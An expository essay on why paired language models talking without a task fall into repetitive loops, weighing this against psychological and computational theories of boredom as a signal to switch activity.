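# Looping conversations between language models as a test of the theory that boredom is a signal to switch

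## Two models talking without a task, and why boredom is relevant

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training in answering a user. In recent years, researchers and hobbyists have connected these assistants in pairs, with no human in the conversation and no task, and looked at what they write to each other. The assistants are free to write about anything, but many of their conversations settle into mutual thanks, spiritual language, farewells that go on for dozens of messages, or a single sentence repeated back and forth word for word.

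A loop is a stretch of conversation in which the same content or the same move keeps returning. Loops are relevant to boredom because several theories in psychology hold that boredom exists to make a person or an animal drop a stale activity and turn to something else. On this view, a system that repeats the same few sentences for twenty turns seems to lack boredom, or at least the part of it that prompts a switch. The question here is what the system detects and what it then does, which is separate from whether a language model feels anything.

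### How the conversation works

Chat models are trained to write the assistant's part in a conversation between a user and an assistant. To make two models talk, a researcher writes a short script that presents each model's replies to the other as user messages. The script starts by sending the first model a seed prompt, a brief opening instruction such as "You have complete freedom". It then passes the first model's reply to the second, the second's answer back to the first, and so on. Researchers call this self-play when both sides are instances of one model and mixed play when they are different models.

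In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) describe the input each model gets in their experiments on how models come to agree. At each turn, a model receives the opening text, all of its own earlier outputs, and the other model's earlier replies entered as user messages. In the more usual version, where the two models alternate, this produces two copies of one growing transcript with opposite labels, so each model is the assistant in its own copy and the user in its partner's.

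The February 2026 study *models have some pretty funny attractor states* had many models talk to copies of themselves with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so each was set up to help a user who had no task. In one transcript, two instances of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, ask each other for the job details they need to tailor a career plan. Neither has a job, and one eventually makes the details up. A commenter on the study added that smaller Claude models often don't accept that their partner is another Claude unless an instruction explains the situation.

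The script also fixes the length in advance. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each per model in the tests it published in April 2026 with the system card (a long technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) used 20 turns. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) used 25, but it counts a message from each side as one turn, so its conversations run to 50 messages.

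On every turn the script calls the model and waits for text. The model cannot leave or stay silent unless the experimenters add an exit option, which lets it end the conversation. It can send an empty message or the word "silence" in brackets, but the script passes either one to the partner to answer. In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview with two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish consider the possibility that models end up in strange places because they have to keep the conversation going. The forced reply limits what loops can show, but the model can still change the subject, for example to tides or chess. Persistence here therefore means staying in a loop when nothing in the set-up requires that topic or style.

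In an invented example, two instances discuss the history of maps for a dozen turns and reach a friendly close. The first writes, "Thank you for this, I'll carry it with me," and the second answers, "And thank you, I'll carry it too." The first replies, "We both carry it, then. Farewell, friend." The second writes, "Farewell, friend, and thank you," and the first answers, "Thank you. Farewell." Ten turns later they are still exchanging thanks and farewells, and neither has raised another subject, although the seed prompt let them discuss anything.

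### What a model has to work with

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step a few hundred times produces a whole reply.

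The model acquires the ability in stages. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue any document but has no settled character. The essay *llms roleplay characters* gives the example of an office email that moves a board meeting and breaks off mid-sentence. To continue it well, a model has to work out what kind of person is writing, here an executive's assistant who wants everyone to read the figures before the meeting.

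Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for all techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and attributes a growing share of recent improvements to them. Three of these techniques matter for loops. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations in which the assistant behaves the way its developers want. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and shifts probability from the rejected reply towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

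Models learn during fine-tuning, as Bowman says in the interview with Fish, and are then "pretty much static during deployment". Two instances of one model are therefore the same network running on two transcripts. This matters for boredom because a person who hears a joke for the ninth time has a brain that the first eight hearings have altered. Nothing in a language model tires or habituates between turn 3 and turn 23; only the text in front of it changes. If a model has a signal that an activity has gone stale, it must compute that signal from the transcript.

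A language model could in principle derive a running measure of staleness from the transcript, which records every repetition more exactly than human memory does. But the same record also makes further repetition more likely. A document in which two lines have alternated ten times will most probably continue with an eleventh round, and next-token prediction trains a model to pick up that kind of regularity. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a model paraphrased a text, then paraphrased its paraphrase, and so on, until the output alternated between two versions. The experimenters attributed this to the self-reinforcing nature of next-token prediction. A staleness signal would therefore have to be strong enough to outweigh the increased probability of another repetition.

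Base models, which have no chat training, also fall into loops. Maiti and colleagues connected two of them, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, and started each conversation with only a seed sentence from a novel, news story or similar source. The researchers read the transcripts and judged that 35 of the 50 conversations became repetitive. Assistant training is therefore not necessary for loops. However, the experiment is weak evidence about boredom because each model received only the other's latest output, which was at most 50 tokens long. Neither model could have detected repetition except within that passage.

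### Attractor states

Researchers often call these end points attractor states, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A dynamical system has a state and a rule that turns each state into the next, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). An attractor is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside and that draws in every path starting from some surrounding region, called its basin. It also contains no smaller set with the same properties. For example, if you enter any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739. An attractor can also be a cycle. Under the rule f(x) = 3.2x(1 − x), nearly every starting value between 0 and 1 eventually alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799.

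Conversations match this definition only loosely. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the same transcript can continue in different ways. The full state of the system is the transcript, which only grows and so can never return to an earlier state, but some feature of the recent messages can settle. Here, an attractor state is a pattern that conversations reach from many starting points and then stay in. The essay *mapping llm attractor states* compares it to a planet held by gravity, a stable pattern that resists disturbance up to a point. Anthropic popularized the term in May 2025, when it described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander proposes that conversations drift because a leaning too slight to notice in one reply grows when a model keeps building on its own output.

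Much depends on which feature has settled, because writers use the one term for at least three.

Two models talking without a task can stay on one topic. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, consciousness was the dominant subject in 72% of the conversations between instances of Claude Sonnet 4, and in fewer than 5% for the later Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Staying on one topic doesn't necessarily make a conversation stale. Two philosophers can discuss consciousness all evening without either getting bored, as long as their arguments keep developing.

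A model's style can stay recognisable across topics. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics, converted every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted the average for each topic to remove most of the differences in subject matter. The final messages still grouped by model. For every model they scored, the distance to the nearest other model's group was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread within its own group. The pattern was the same when the models weren't assigned sides. This is little evidence for or against a theory of boredom, because people also keep a recognisable manner from one subject to the next and can still get bored.

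The words themselves can also repeat. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two instances of GPT-5.2 that had been discussing rock climbing ended up sending the line "Grades are local" back and forth in identical messages. This loop is similar to the two alternating numbers, but in conversation. It is the most direct test of a staleness signal, because a message identical to the last one adds nothing, and even a crude text comparison would detect the repetition.

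### Boredom and the puzzle

Psychologists use "boredom" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Danckert, Mugon and colleagues (2018), in *Boredom*, define it as the unpleasant feeling of wanting to engage one's mind and finding nothing to engage it with. Without that wanting, a person with nothing to do is apathetic, or perhaps just resting, rather than restless and bored. They also separate state boredom, a passing episode, from trait boredom, a lasting tendency to respond badly to such episodes.

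They explain what boredom does by comparing it to pain. The function of pain is to make a person let go of a hot pan, and boredom similarly signals that a change is needed, without indicating which one. Functional theories of boredom define or explain it by what it does for the agent, above all by prompting change. They differ over what triggers the signal. Leaving the feeling aside, they share the idea of a switching signal, an internal state that rises as an activity goes stale and makes the agent more likely to change activity. Most of them predict no boredom during engagement, when the agent's attention is successfully and willingly occupied.

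An agent with a switching signal, free to talk about anything, should change the subject when the conversation goes stale. Pairs of language models have that freedom, but they often carry on even when the staleness is visible in the transcript. Anthropic observed that some pairs begin by inventing a small task, but this structure fades within a few turns, and the models then either signal a desire to end the exchange or drift into repetition. Humans in the same position might do better for reasons that have little to do with boredom. According to another comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, people get hungry, cold and sleepy by turns, and those cycles alone would keep changing the subject.

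Some experimenters write a signal to switch into the models' instructions. Simhi and colleagues tell their models at every turn not to repeat arguments they have already made. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in which one model plays the human user, the instructions forbid that model to end the conversation and require it to restart the exchange whenever it stalls or turns repetitive. These instructions are precautions, and nobody measured what would have happened without them, but the experimenters evidently did not count on the models to switch without being told.

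A transcript of forty farewells is compatible with four explanations. The models may lack a boredom signal. The signal could be present but blocked, if a model registers staleness but a tendency to repeat earlier text, or a trained habit of following the user's lead, keeps it from acting. The signal could also be present but not triggered, because what looks stale to a reader may count as engagement for a system trained towards warmth and agreement. In that case, functional theories predict no switch. Or the test could be at fault, as when a model never receives the earlier turns. Telling these explanations apart takes experiments that change the option to exit, the conversation partner, the training or the model's internal state.

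## What theories of boredom as a switching signal predict

Whether a loop counts as evidence against a switching signal depends on what triggers the signal. In some theories the trigger is fading emotion. In others it involves attention, meaning, or the gap between the engagement a person wants and the engagement they have. In a long exchange of farewells, the words can repeat while the warmth keeps growing, in which case a theory based on repetition predicts boredom sooner than one based on emotion.

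### Fading emotion

Many psychologists treat emotions as information about goals. Happiness indicates success, sadness a loss that can't be recovered, anxiety a threat, and anger an obstacle that the person may still overcome. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, point out that this doesn't explain when people switch from one goal to another. They propose that boredom is the signal to look for a new goal. It comes when the emotional response to the current goal has faded and a different goal would be more worth pursuing. How soon this happens depends on how long the original response lasts. The happiness of a wedding lasts longer than the pleasure of a free balloon, but even a honeymoon couple eventually tire of lounging about and go back to work.

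On this account, boredom makes people want a change from their present state, whether or not the change is pleasant. Someone who has tired of a funny film may want a sad one, and a driver stuck in traffic may stare at the wreck while passing it. Bench and Lench also expect boredom to draw attention to new stimuli, set the mind wandering and raise bodily arousal. It should show in the face and posture too, which might lead other people to help change the situation. Most of these are predictions for future experiments, because few had been done. Bench and Lench cite a review that found about 128 articles each on the effects of happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger, while a similar search for experiments on boredom found 12.

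In a conversation between language models, a remark such as "we seem to be going in circles" is the closest equivalent to a bored facial expression. It invites the partner to change the subject, so it would count as part of the predicted behaviour even if the model that wrote it carried on as before.

The trigger, a fading emotional response, is harder to apply to language models, because a transcript doesn't show whether a model has anything like an emotional response, let alone whether it is fading. But if each message is more heartfelt than the last, the response may not have faded, and the theory gives no reason to expect the signal to rise until the escalation levels off. Twenty turns of equally fervent thanks are therefore better evidence of a missing signal than twenty turns of increasingly fervent thanks.

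### Boredom as a role

The philosopher Elpidorou, in *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, defines boredom entirely by its role. A state is boredom if and only if it plays that role, whatever it feels like. Similarly, Elpidorou says, a chair is a structure people can sit on, whether it is made of metal, wood or inflatable plastic. Under this definition, boredom doesn't require a brain like ours, so animals could be bored and, as Elpidorou says explicitly, so could machines.

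In Elpidorou's account, the role of boredom has an input, an output and a transition between them. The input is the agent's perception that its cognitive engagement is unsatisfactory. Engagement is satisfactory when the agent can pay attention to its situation and finds the mental effort of doing so acceptable. The output is satisfactory engagement again. In the transition, an unpleasant feeling, a wandering mind and a desire to do something else together move the agent towards satisfactory engagement. Elpidorou insists on including the transition because a list of situations and the behaviour that follows them would be only the beginnings of a behaviourist theory.

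Boredom in this sense requires more than a switching signal. Suppose a programmer gives a model a counter that rises with every identical message and ends the conversation at five. The counter is a switching signal because it tracks staleness and makes a change more likely, but it isn't boredom because the repetition frustrates no need for engagement. Finding a switching signal in a language model therefore wouldn't settle whether the model gets bored, though on a functional theory a model without one can't get bored.

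Elpidorou denies that repetition is necessary or sufficient for boredom. Religious rituals, music and some comedy routines gain meaning through repetition, and whether someone finds them dull depends on their expectations and beliefs. People can also relieve boredom without changing activities, by reconsidering what the current one is worth or turning it into a game. Two models that competed to give the shortest goodbye might have been responding to boredom in this way, and a researcher who counted only changes of topic would miss it.

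Elpidorou sets aside whether boredom evolved for its role, which makes the functional theory easier to apply to language models, since nobody designed them to get bored. But in the same essay he concedes that defenders of the theory still need to provide biological and evolutionary evidence, and that so far it mostly fits known findings instead of generating new ones. He also says the theory would be wrong if psychologists had good reason to class a completely apathetic state as boredom, because boredom would then not be a push towards change.

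### Attention and meaning

In *The Unengaged Mind*, Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues (2012) define boredom as an inability to engage attention with the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity would require. Their definition also requires that the person focus on this failure and blame the environment for it. A language model could detect that two messages match without meeting this definition, because it might not represent any failure of its own to engage or attribute that failure to its partner.

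In a language model, "attention" means calculating how much each earlier token should influence the next one. This calculation runs at every step, however dull the text, so it can't lapse the way a student's attention does in a lecture. A lapse in the psychological sense would have to show up in some other way, such as replies that no longer respond to what the partner wrote.

Even in people, paying attention may not be enough to prevent boredom. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) gives the example of military drone operators, who have to watch their screens closely and reportedly find the work boring. They are paying attention, but the work engages them less than they want. A theory of boredom therefore has to explain what makes engagement adequate for a particular person.

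*Boring thoughts and bored minds* (Westgate and Wilson, 2018) adds meaning as a separate cause of boredom. In this model, people become bored when an activity's mental demands are too low or too high for their available resources, or when the activity doesn't match their valued goals. Either mismatch is enough to cause boredom. A person with no valued goals also lacks meaning in this sense. The model covers boredom with one's own thoughts as well as with outside activities.

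Two models exchanging thanks seem to meet both conditions for boredom. Another "thank you" demands almost nothing from a system that can write a legal brief, and the seed prompt gives it no goal. The second condition fails, however, if post-training has left the model with a goal such as being gracious to whoever is writing to it. Then every exchange of thanks serves a valued goal, and low demand is the only remaining source of boredom. A test based on this theory would vary demand and goals separately, for instance by giving the models a goal that the repetition serves and then one that it obstructs.

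### Exploring, exploiting and the right amount of engagement

An animal feeding at a bush has to decide when to move on. Leaving too early wastes a known supply of food, and staying too long keeps the animal from finding a better bush. Researchers call this the balance between exploitation and exploration, and Danckert has argued that boredom arose as a signal for managing it. According to Danckert and Elpidorou, the signal both registers that the agent is getting too little from what it is doing and prompts it to explore.

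Some persistence is sensible, because, as Danckert and Elpidorou argue, an agent that always pursued novelty would never benefit from what it had found and would soon get used to novelty itself. They also deny that novelty alone cures boredom, since a speech in an unknown language is new but may be meaningless, while a familiar family meal may mean a great deal. Two models that stay on one rich subject could therefore be exploiting it, but two that keep repeating the same line to each other have nothing left to exploit.

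On opportunity-cost accounts, boredom rises as the activities an agent gives up become more attractive relative to its current one. A dull conversation should therefore be more boring when the agent knows of something better to do. Danckert and Elpidorou object that effort and fatigue also accompany rising opportunity costs, so these costs can't distinguish boredom from either.

In one theory, boredom signals departure from a "Goldilocks zone" of engagement, neither too little nor too much. For this to work, an agent must have a desired level of engagement, monitor its current level, and compare the two. *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea through a comparison with body temperature, which the body corrects when it leaves a certain range. Danckert, Eastwood and Elpidorou are among the co-authors, so some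 of the agreement between these theories comes from shared authorship.

The idea can be written as a signal that depends on current engagement, E, and an acceptable range from L to U. The signal is zero while E is within the range and grows as E moves outside it. Trudel and colleagues describe how engagement can leave the range at each end. Monotonous surroundings leave a person nothing to work out, so engagement drops. In chaotic ones, the person can't make sense of the information and eventually stops trying. A word-for-word loop fits the monotonous case, while two models that drifted into strings of invented symbols would be closer to the chaotic one.

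L and U can move, unlike the range for body temperature. Trudel and colleagues propose that people adjust the range from experience and learn to foresee boring situations, so they can avoid a dull party as well as leave one. Someone who comes to expect too much of every activity will be bored often. A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so any foresight about dull conversations would have to come from training, but the range could still shift within a single transcript.

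The moving range also makes the theory harder to test. Trudel and colleagues place relaxation at the lower edge of the range, where a person makes little effort and wants nothing more. A defender of the theory could describe any loop as relaxation and conclude that the signal should not have risen. To rule this out, an experimenter needs an independent way to measure or set what the agent expects. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest changing people's expectations before giving them tasks that vary in repetitiveness. With language models, the seed prompt could tell them to expect a demanding discussion in some conversations and idle chat in others. If the range matters, models told to expect a demanding discussion should abandon an exchange of pleasantries sooner.

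### Boredom in curious machines

Computer scientists have built versions of the switching signal. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes a program with two main parts. A controller chooses actions, and a "world model" learns to predict what will happen next. In the simplest design, the controller receives a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. If e(t) is the size of the error at step t, the reward is

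r(t) = e(t).

The controller therefore seeks out situations that the world model predicts poorly. As the world model learns from its errors, it predicts each situation better, and the controller gets less reward there. The controller, which Schmidhuber calls "bored" at this point, then moves on.

The design has a flaw, which Schmidhuber identifies. Some events are random, and no amount of experience makes them predictable. A controller that could watch dice would watch them forever, because the world model would go on guessing wrong and the reward would never fall. Schmidhuber's solution is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. In simplified form,

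r(t) = e(t−1) − e(t).

The program now gets no reward from dice, because its prediction errors don't shrink. In the full design, another module estimates how reliable the predictions are, and the controller tries to maximise the sum of future changes in that estimate, with later changes counting for less. The controller can therefore take a step that brings no improvement if it leads to a state where the predictions will improve. Schmidhuber tested the program in an artificial world of 100 states that behaved partly at random. The program's errors about the predictable parts fell up to ten times faster than those of a program that explored at random.

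Later learning-progress models keep this principle but measure progress differently. Danckert and Elpidorou bring it back into psychology by proposing that human boredom responds both to prediction error and to how fast the error is changing. They use this proposal to answer a puzzle about theories on which the brain works to minimise prediction error. If those theories are right, an agent ought to find a dark room and stay there, because nothing in it is surprising. Danckert and Elpidorou propose that boredom makes the agent leave, since it can reduce its errors only where it still has some.

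A word-for-word loop is something like a dark room, because every message is almost perfectly predictable. Theories based on novelty and theories based on learning progress both predict that an agent would leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prediction errors over six turns are 8, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The novelty reward equals the error on each turn. The progress reward is the drop in error from the previous turn, so from the second turn on it is 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Both rewards are zero by the sixth turn.

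Novelty and progress theories make different predictions about a loop in which the wording keeps changing. Suppose two models say goodbye in new phrases each time, with random choices of image and emoji, so that the prediction error stays at 5 on every turn. An agent rewarded for novelty still gets 5 each time and has no reason to stop, while an agent rewarded for progress, meaning a drop in error, gets nothing and should leave almost at once. If models persist in such an exchange, that is evidence against a progress signal but very little evidence against a novelty signal. The result also depends on how the agent measures novelty, because an agent that compared messages by meaning rather than wording would find no novelty in a rephrased goodbye.

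Applying this theory to chat models raises two complications. First, their weights are fixed during a conversation, so if learning meant a change in the weights, the theory would predict that everything bores them. The sensible measure is progress within the transcript, where predictions of a repeated pattern improve for a while and then stop improving. Second, Schmidhuber's controller moves on because its training rewards it for doing so, whereas pretraining rewards a chat model for predicting human text and post-training rewards it for good answers. If a chat model has a switching signal, it is probably a by-product, perhaps of imitating people who change the subject when they are bored.

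### What an agent with the signal should do

The theories differ on what triggers boredom but share a set of predictions about behaviour. These predictions depend on three assumptions that might not hold for two language models: the agent detects the sameness, the activity is not engaging by the agent's own standards, and the signal reaches whatever selects the next action. Most of the predictions also require an alternative the agent could take up.

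If repetition strengthens the signal to switch, the chance of leaving the loop should rise from turn to turn among the conversations still in it. Leaving eventually is not enough to show a signal, because an agent without one that changed the subject at random, with a 10% chance on every turn, would have done so by turn 20 in about 88% of conversations. The prediction applies only if the agent detects the repetition, which is easy with identical messages and harder with paraphrases. The user label on the partner's messages may also make the loop harder to detect, because what a reader sees as a joint loop might look to the model like a user who keeps saying thank you and deserves a polite answer.

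The agent should take up another subject when one is available. Danckert and colleagues suggest that boredom may be most common between goals, when one is complete and the next not yet chosen, and a conversation that has reached a friendly close is at that point. Elpidorou, however, describes the desire in boredom as "thin", because it amounts to the command "Do something else!" without specifying what. The agent must therefore be able to come up with an alternative. A seed prompt that allows any topic does not meet this condition if the model no longer generates new topics forty messages into a farewell. A stronger test would mention a few specific topics at the start and check whether the models return to them when the conversation becomes repetitive.

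An agent that can leave should do so, provided it knows that the exit exists and has no stronger reason to stay. People also leave conversations because they have finished, so a model that ends the exchange right after the first goodbye may be following ordinary manners. If a switching signal is responsible, models should use the exit more as repetition increases, including in conversations where nobody has said goodbye.

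The prediction that bored agents seek novelty even when it is unpleasant comes most directly from Bench and Lench. It distinguishes boredom from a preference for pleasant things. A model that left a stale exchange of compliments for a cheerful subject might only be showing a preference for cheerful subjects. If it switched to a subject it normally avoids, the staleness of the exchange would better explain the switch. An experimenter would have to establish beforehand which subjects the model avoids. The prediction applies only to monotony. Someone bored by too much information may want something simpler, and Trudel and colleagues discuss a computational account in which mental effort leads people to return to what they already know.

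### How an agent can have the signal and stay

A small calculation shows how a strong signal can leave no trace in behaviour. All the numbers in it are invented. Let b(t) be the strength of the switching signal at turn t of a loop, starting from b(0) = 0. On each turn the agent keeps 80% of the previous value and adds 0.9 for another stale message:

b(t) = 0.8 · b(t−1) + 0.9.

The signal, b, rises quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling of 4.5. If the agent changes the subject when b passes 3, it does so at turn 5, when b is 3.03.

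The example also includes a pull towards copying, which builds up as a transcript repeats itself. This pull is assumed to grow by 0.9 per turn, and the agent acts on the difference between it and the boredom signal.

| Turn | Switching signal | Pull towards copying | Net push to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.80 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.70 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 3.60 | −0.94 |
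| 5 | 3.03 | 4.50 | −1.47 |
| 10 | 4.02 | 9.00 | −4.98 |

The net push never rises above zero. The signal gains at most 0.9 per turn, and usually less because part of its old value decays, so it can't catch up with a pull that gains 0.9 every turn. By turn 10 the signal is well past the level that would have ended the loop, but the transcript looks identical to that of an agent with no signal.

A real pull towards copying can't grow forever, because a probability can't exceed 1, but even a constant pull can delay or prevent a switch. With a constant pull of 1, the agent changes the subject at turn 10 instead of turn 5, so an experiment that stopped at turn 8 would record a failure to switch. With a constant pull of 1.5, the agent never changes the subject. An experimenter could test this explanation by rewriting the earlier messages in different words but with the same content. The pull towards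 copying should weaken, while a boredom signal that tracked content would stay about as strong, so the agent should then break out of the loop.

### Four explanations for persistence

An agent may stay in a loop because it has no switching signal. Either nothing inside it rises as the activity goes stale, or something rises but does not affect behaviour under any conditions, which makes it only a detector of staleness.

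The signal may instead be blocked, so that it rises but can't bring about a switch. Elpidorou's examples are a long shift and a tedious meeting, which the bored person can't leave. Boredom can also malfunction when someone is free to leave but can't find the resources to start anything else. For two models in a script that demands a reply on every turn, the obvious block is that they can't leave. Elpidorou adds that boredom without escape may give way to apathy or resignation, so the early turns of a loop deserve more weight than the late ones. A model that tried three times to change the subject before it began repeating thanks has behaved differently from one that never tried, even if their last twenty messages are identical.

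With a satisfied signal, the mechanism works but isn't triggered because the agent is engaged. Human rituals are an example. Danckert and Elpidorou also count meditation as engagement, although almost nothing visibly happens. An exchange of gratitude might engage a chat model in the same way.

An outweighed signal rises and pushes towards a change, but something else pushes harder towards staying. Elpidorou mentions schools and workplaces, where people have strong incentives to continue with a boring task. In the calculation above, the pull towards copying outweighs the signal. A way out helps an agent whose signal is blocked, but it may do nothing for an agent whose reasons to stay are stronger than its boredom.

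A loop is stronger evidence for one of these explanations over another when the two differ more in how probable they make it. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds between the two explanations by this ratio gives the new odds.

A model might stay in a loop because it has no boredom signal, or because it has one but lacks an exit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when a conversation offers no exit, a model without a signal stays in the loop 95% of the time, and a model with a blocked signal stays 85% of the time because it can sometimes escape by changing the subject. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. A reader who initially found the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of "no signal" to only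 53% after reading a transcript of forty farewells.

If both models are given an exit, the model without a signal still stays in 90% of conversations, because it occasionally leaves for unrelated reasons. The model whose signal had been blocked stays in only 20%. Staying is now 4.5 times as likely without a signal as with one (0.90/0.20), which raises the same reader's probability that a model has no signal from 50% to 82%. Leaving would be evidence for a signal, because it is 8 times as likely with one (80%) as without one (10%).

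More transcripts without an exit are a poor substitute for transcripts with one. Twenty independent loops with a ratio of about 1.12 each would give a combined ratio of about 9, but that result depends on the 85% figure, which is a guess about how a model with a signal behaves when it can't leave. If the true figure is 95%, each transcript has a ratio of exactly 1, and no number of transcripts would change the odds.

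A model that continues a conversation it could leave may still have a boredom signal. The signal may be satisfied because the conversation is engaging enough, or something else may outweigh it. To test the first explanation, experimenters have to change how engaging the conversation is, for instance by varying the partner, the subject or the model's expectations. To test the second, they have to weaken whatever keeps the model in the conversation, or measure the signal inside the model while its behaviour stays the same.

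## When bored people and animals switch, and when they do not

If the functional theories are right, people have a switching signal, and some other animals probably do too. Their behaviour therefore shows how much persistence to expect from a system with a working signal. Twenty turns of farewells would be good evidence that a language model lacks the signal if bored people nearly always changed what they were doing, but they are much weaker evidence if bored people often carry on.

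### Choosing unpleasant pictures

In 2019 Bench and Lench published three experiments testing their prediction that bored people seek change even when it is unpleasant. They bored people by showing them the same pictures repeatedly. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs and results.

In the simplest experiment, 55 students looked at repetitive neutral pictures, rated their boredom, and chose between more neutral pictures and a new set that included cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant set, and the more bored students were more likely to choose it. But the experiment had no comparison group, since every student had seen the repetitive pictures. The unpleasant set was also the only new option.

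A larger experiment fixed both problems. Bench and Lench randomly assigned 150 people to view repeated neutral pictures for about 12 minutes, briefly, or not at all. This time, participants chose between two new sets, one unpleasant and one neutral. The bored group chose the unpleasant set more often and reported a stronger desire for novelty, and that desire statistically explained part of the difference in choices. Bench explains that "novel" means emotionally different from the current state. By that definition, new neutral pictures offer little novelty to someone who has just spent 12 minutes looking at neutral pictures.

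In the last experiment, 145 people grew moderately bored with either pleasant or unpleasant pictures, then chose among four new sets: one more positive, one more negative, one neutral and one similar to what they had just seen. Over 70% picked a set that differed from the earlier pictures. That figure means little by itself, because three of the four sets differed and random choice would have given 75%. The direction of the choices is better evidence. People tired of pleasant pictures often chose more negative ones, those tired of unpleasant pictures tended to do the reverse, and in both groups the desire people reported predicted their choice.

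These results support a link between momentary boredom and switching, but Dolan notes that each person made a single choice in a laboratory, most participants were students, and nobody checked whether the new pictures relieved the boredom. The comparison with language models is also limited, because the experimenters stopped the boring activity, laid out the alternatives and asked for a decision. Two models in a loop get no such interruption and have to think of another subject themselves. These experiments don't show how often bored people manage to do that.

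### Electric shocks

In *Challenges of the disengaged mind*, Wilson et al. (2014) came closer to the models' situation by giving people nothing to do. In most of their 11 studies, students sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or pens, and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. When people did this at home, 32% admitted to cheating, for example by checking a phone or leaving their chair.

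The best-known of these studies added a button that delivered an electric shock. The participants had already felt the shock, and 42 of them had said they would pay to avoid another. During 15 minutes alone, 18 of those 42 pressed the button anyway (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women). One man shocked himself 190 times. Wilson et al. concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred pain.

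Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) re-examined the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. Most of the 42 people never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. The shock was barely unpleasant, with an average rating of 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. People also rated the time alone as somewhat enjoyable. When the experimenters asked the 18 who pressed the button for their reasons, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock and only 4 mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had started with a view similar to their critics' and that the low enjoyment had surprised them.

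For a theory of switching, the motive matters more than the enjoyment. A curious person would press the shock button whether or not the room was boring. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible motives in four experiments with 254 people, reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment they provided four buttons, for a familiar, a weaker, a stronger and a random shock, and 62 of 70 people (89%) shocked themselves. The share was 80% in another group, who had to try every button beforehand and so had less to be curious about. A further group had a button that did nothing, which they could have used as a harmless distraction, but 88% of them still took shocks. Helping people to think of pleasant topics made no significant difference either.

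The timing is also hard to explain by boredom. If boredom is a signal to switch, it should grow over time, and people should press the button more towards the end. In the two experiments that recorded timing, they pressed most in the first few minutes. The first press came after an average of 47 seconds in one and 29 seconds in the other, which is early for boredom to have built up. The later decline is harder to interpret, because the button may have lost its novelty too. The number of shocks rose with reported boredom in the first experiment, but Eder and colleagues did not find this link in the others. They conclude that curiosity is the more likely motive. The shock studies therefore add little to the picture experiments as evidence that boredom makes people switch.

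### Feeling the push and not starting anything

*A Failure to Launch* (Mugon, Struk and Danckert, 2018) examined trait boredom, also called boredom proneness, in seven large samples of undergraduates. Students who were more prone to boredom scored lower on "locomotion", a readiness to get on with things. Mugon and colleagues suggest that such people may be unable to tell which options are worth more, so every option seems equally dull.

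On this reading, boredom does signal the person to switch, but the person can't choose what to switch to. *Examining the Longitudinal Associations between Adjustment Disorder Symptoms and Boredom during COVID-19* refers to a "desire bind", in which a bored person badly wants to do something but can't find anything they want to do. A language model might likewise detect that an exchange of thanks has become repetitive but fail to produce another subject.

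The evidence for a failure to launch is indirect, though. A correlation between boredom proneness and locomotion doesn't show that a bored person fails to act at a given moment. Mugon and colleagues also raise the possibility that the cause runs the other way, since people who readily start things may give boredom less chance to develop. Proneness also isn't a good measure of momentary boredom. According to *Same Same but Different*, the two correlate only moderately, and in Bench and Lench's experiment with 55 students, momentary boredom predicted who would switch while proneness did not. Gorelik (2024), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trait Boredom as a Lack of Agency*, adds that existing measures of the trait lack validity.

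People also respond to boredom in ways that an observer might not count as switching. In Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?* (2025), Lench says that some people look for new activities or goals, while others react with frustration or self-blame. Someone who stays at the same desk and blames themselves has responded to the signal without changing activity.

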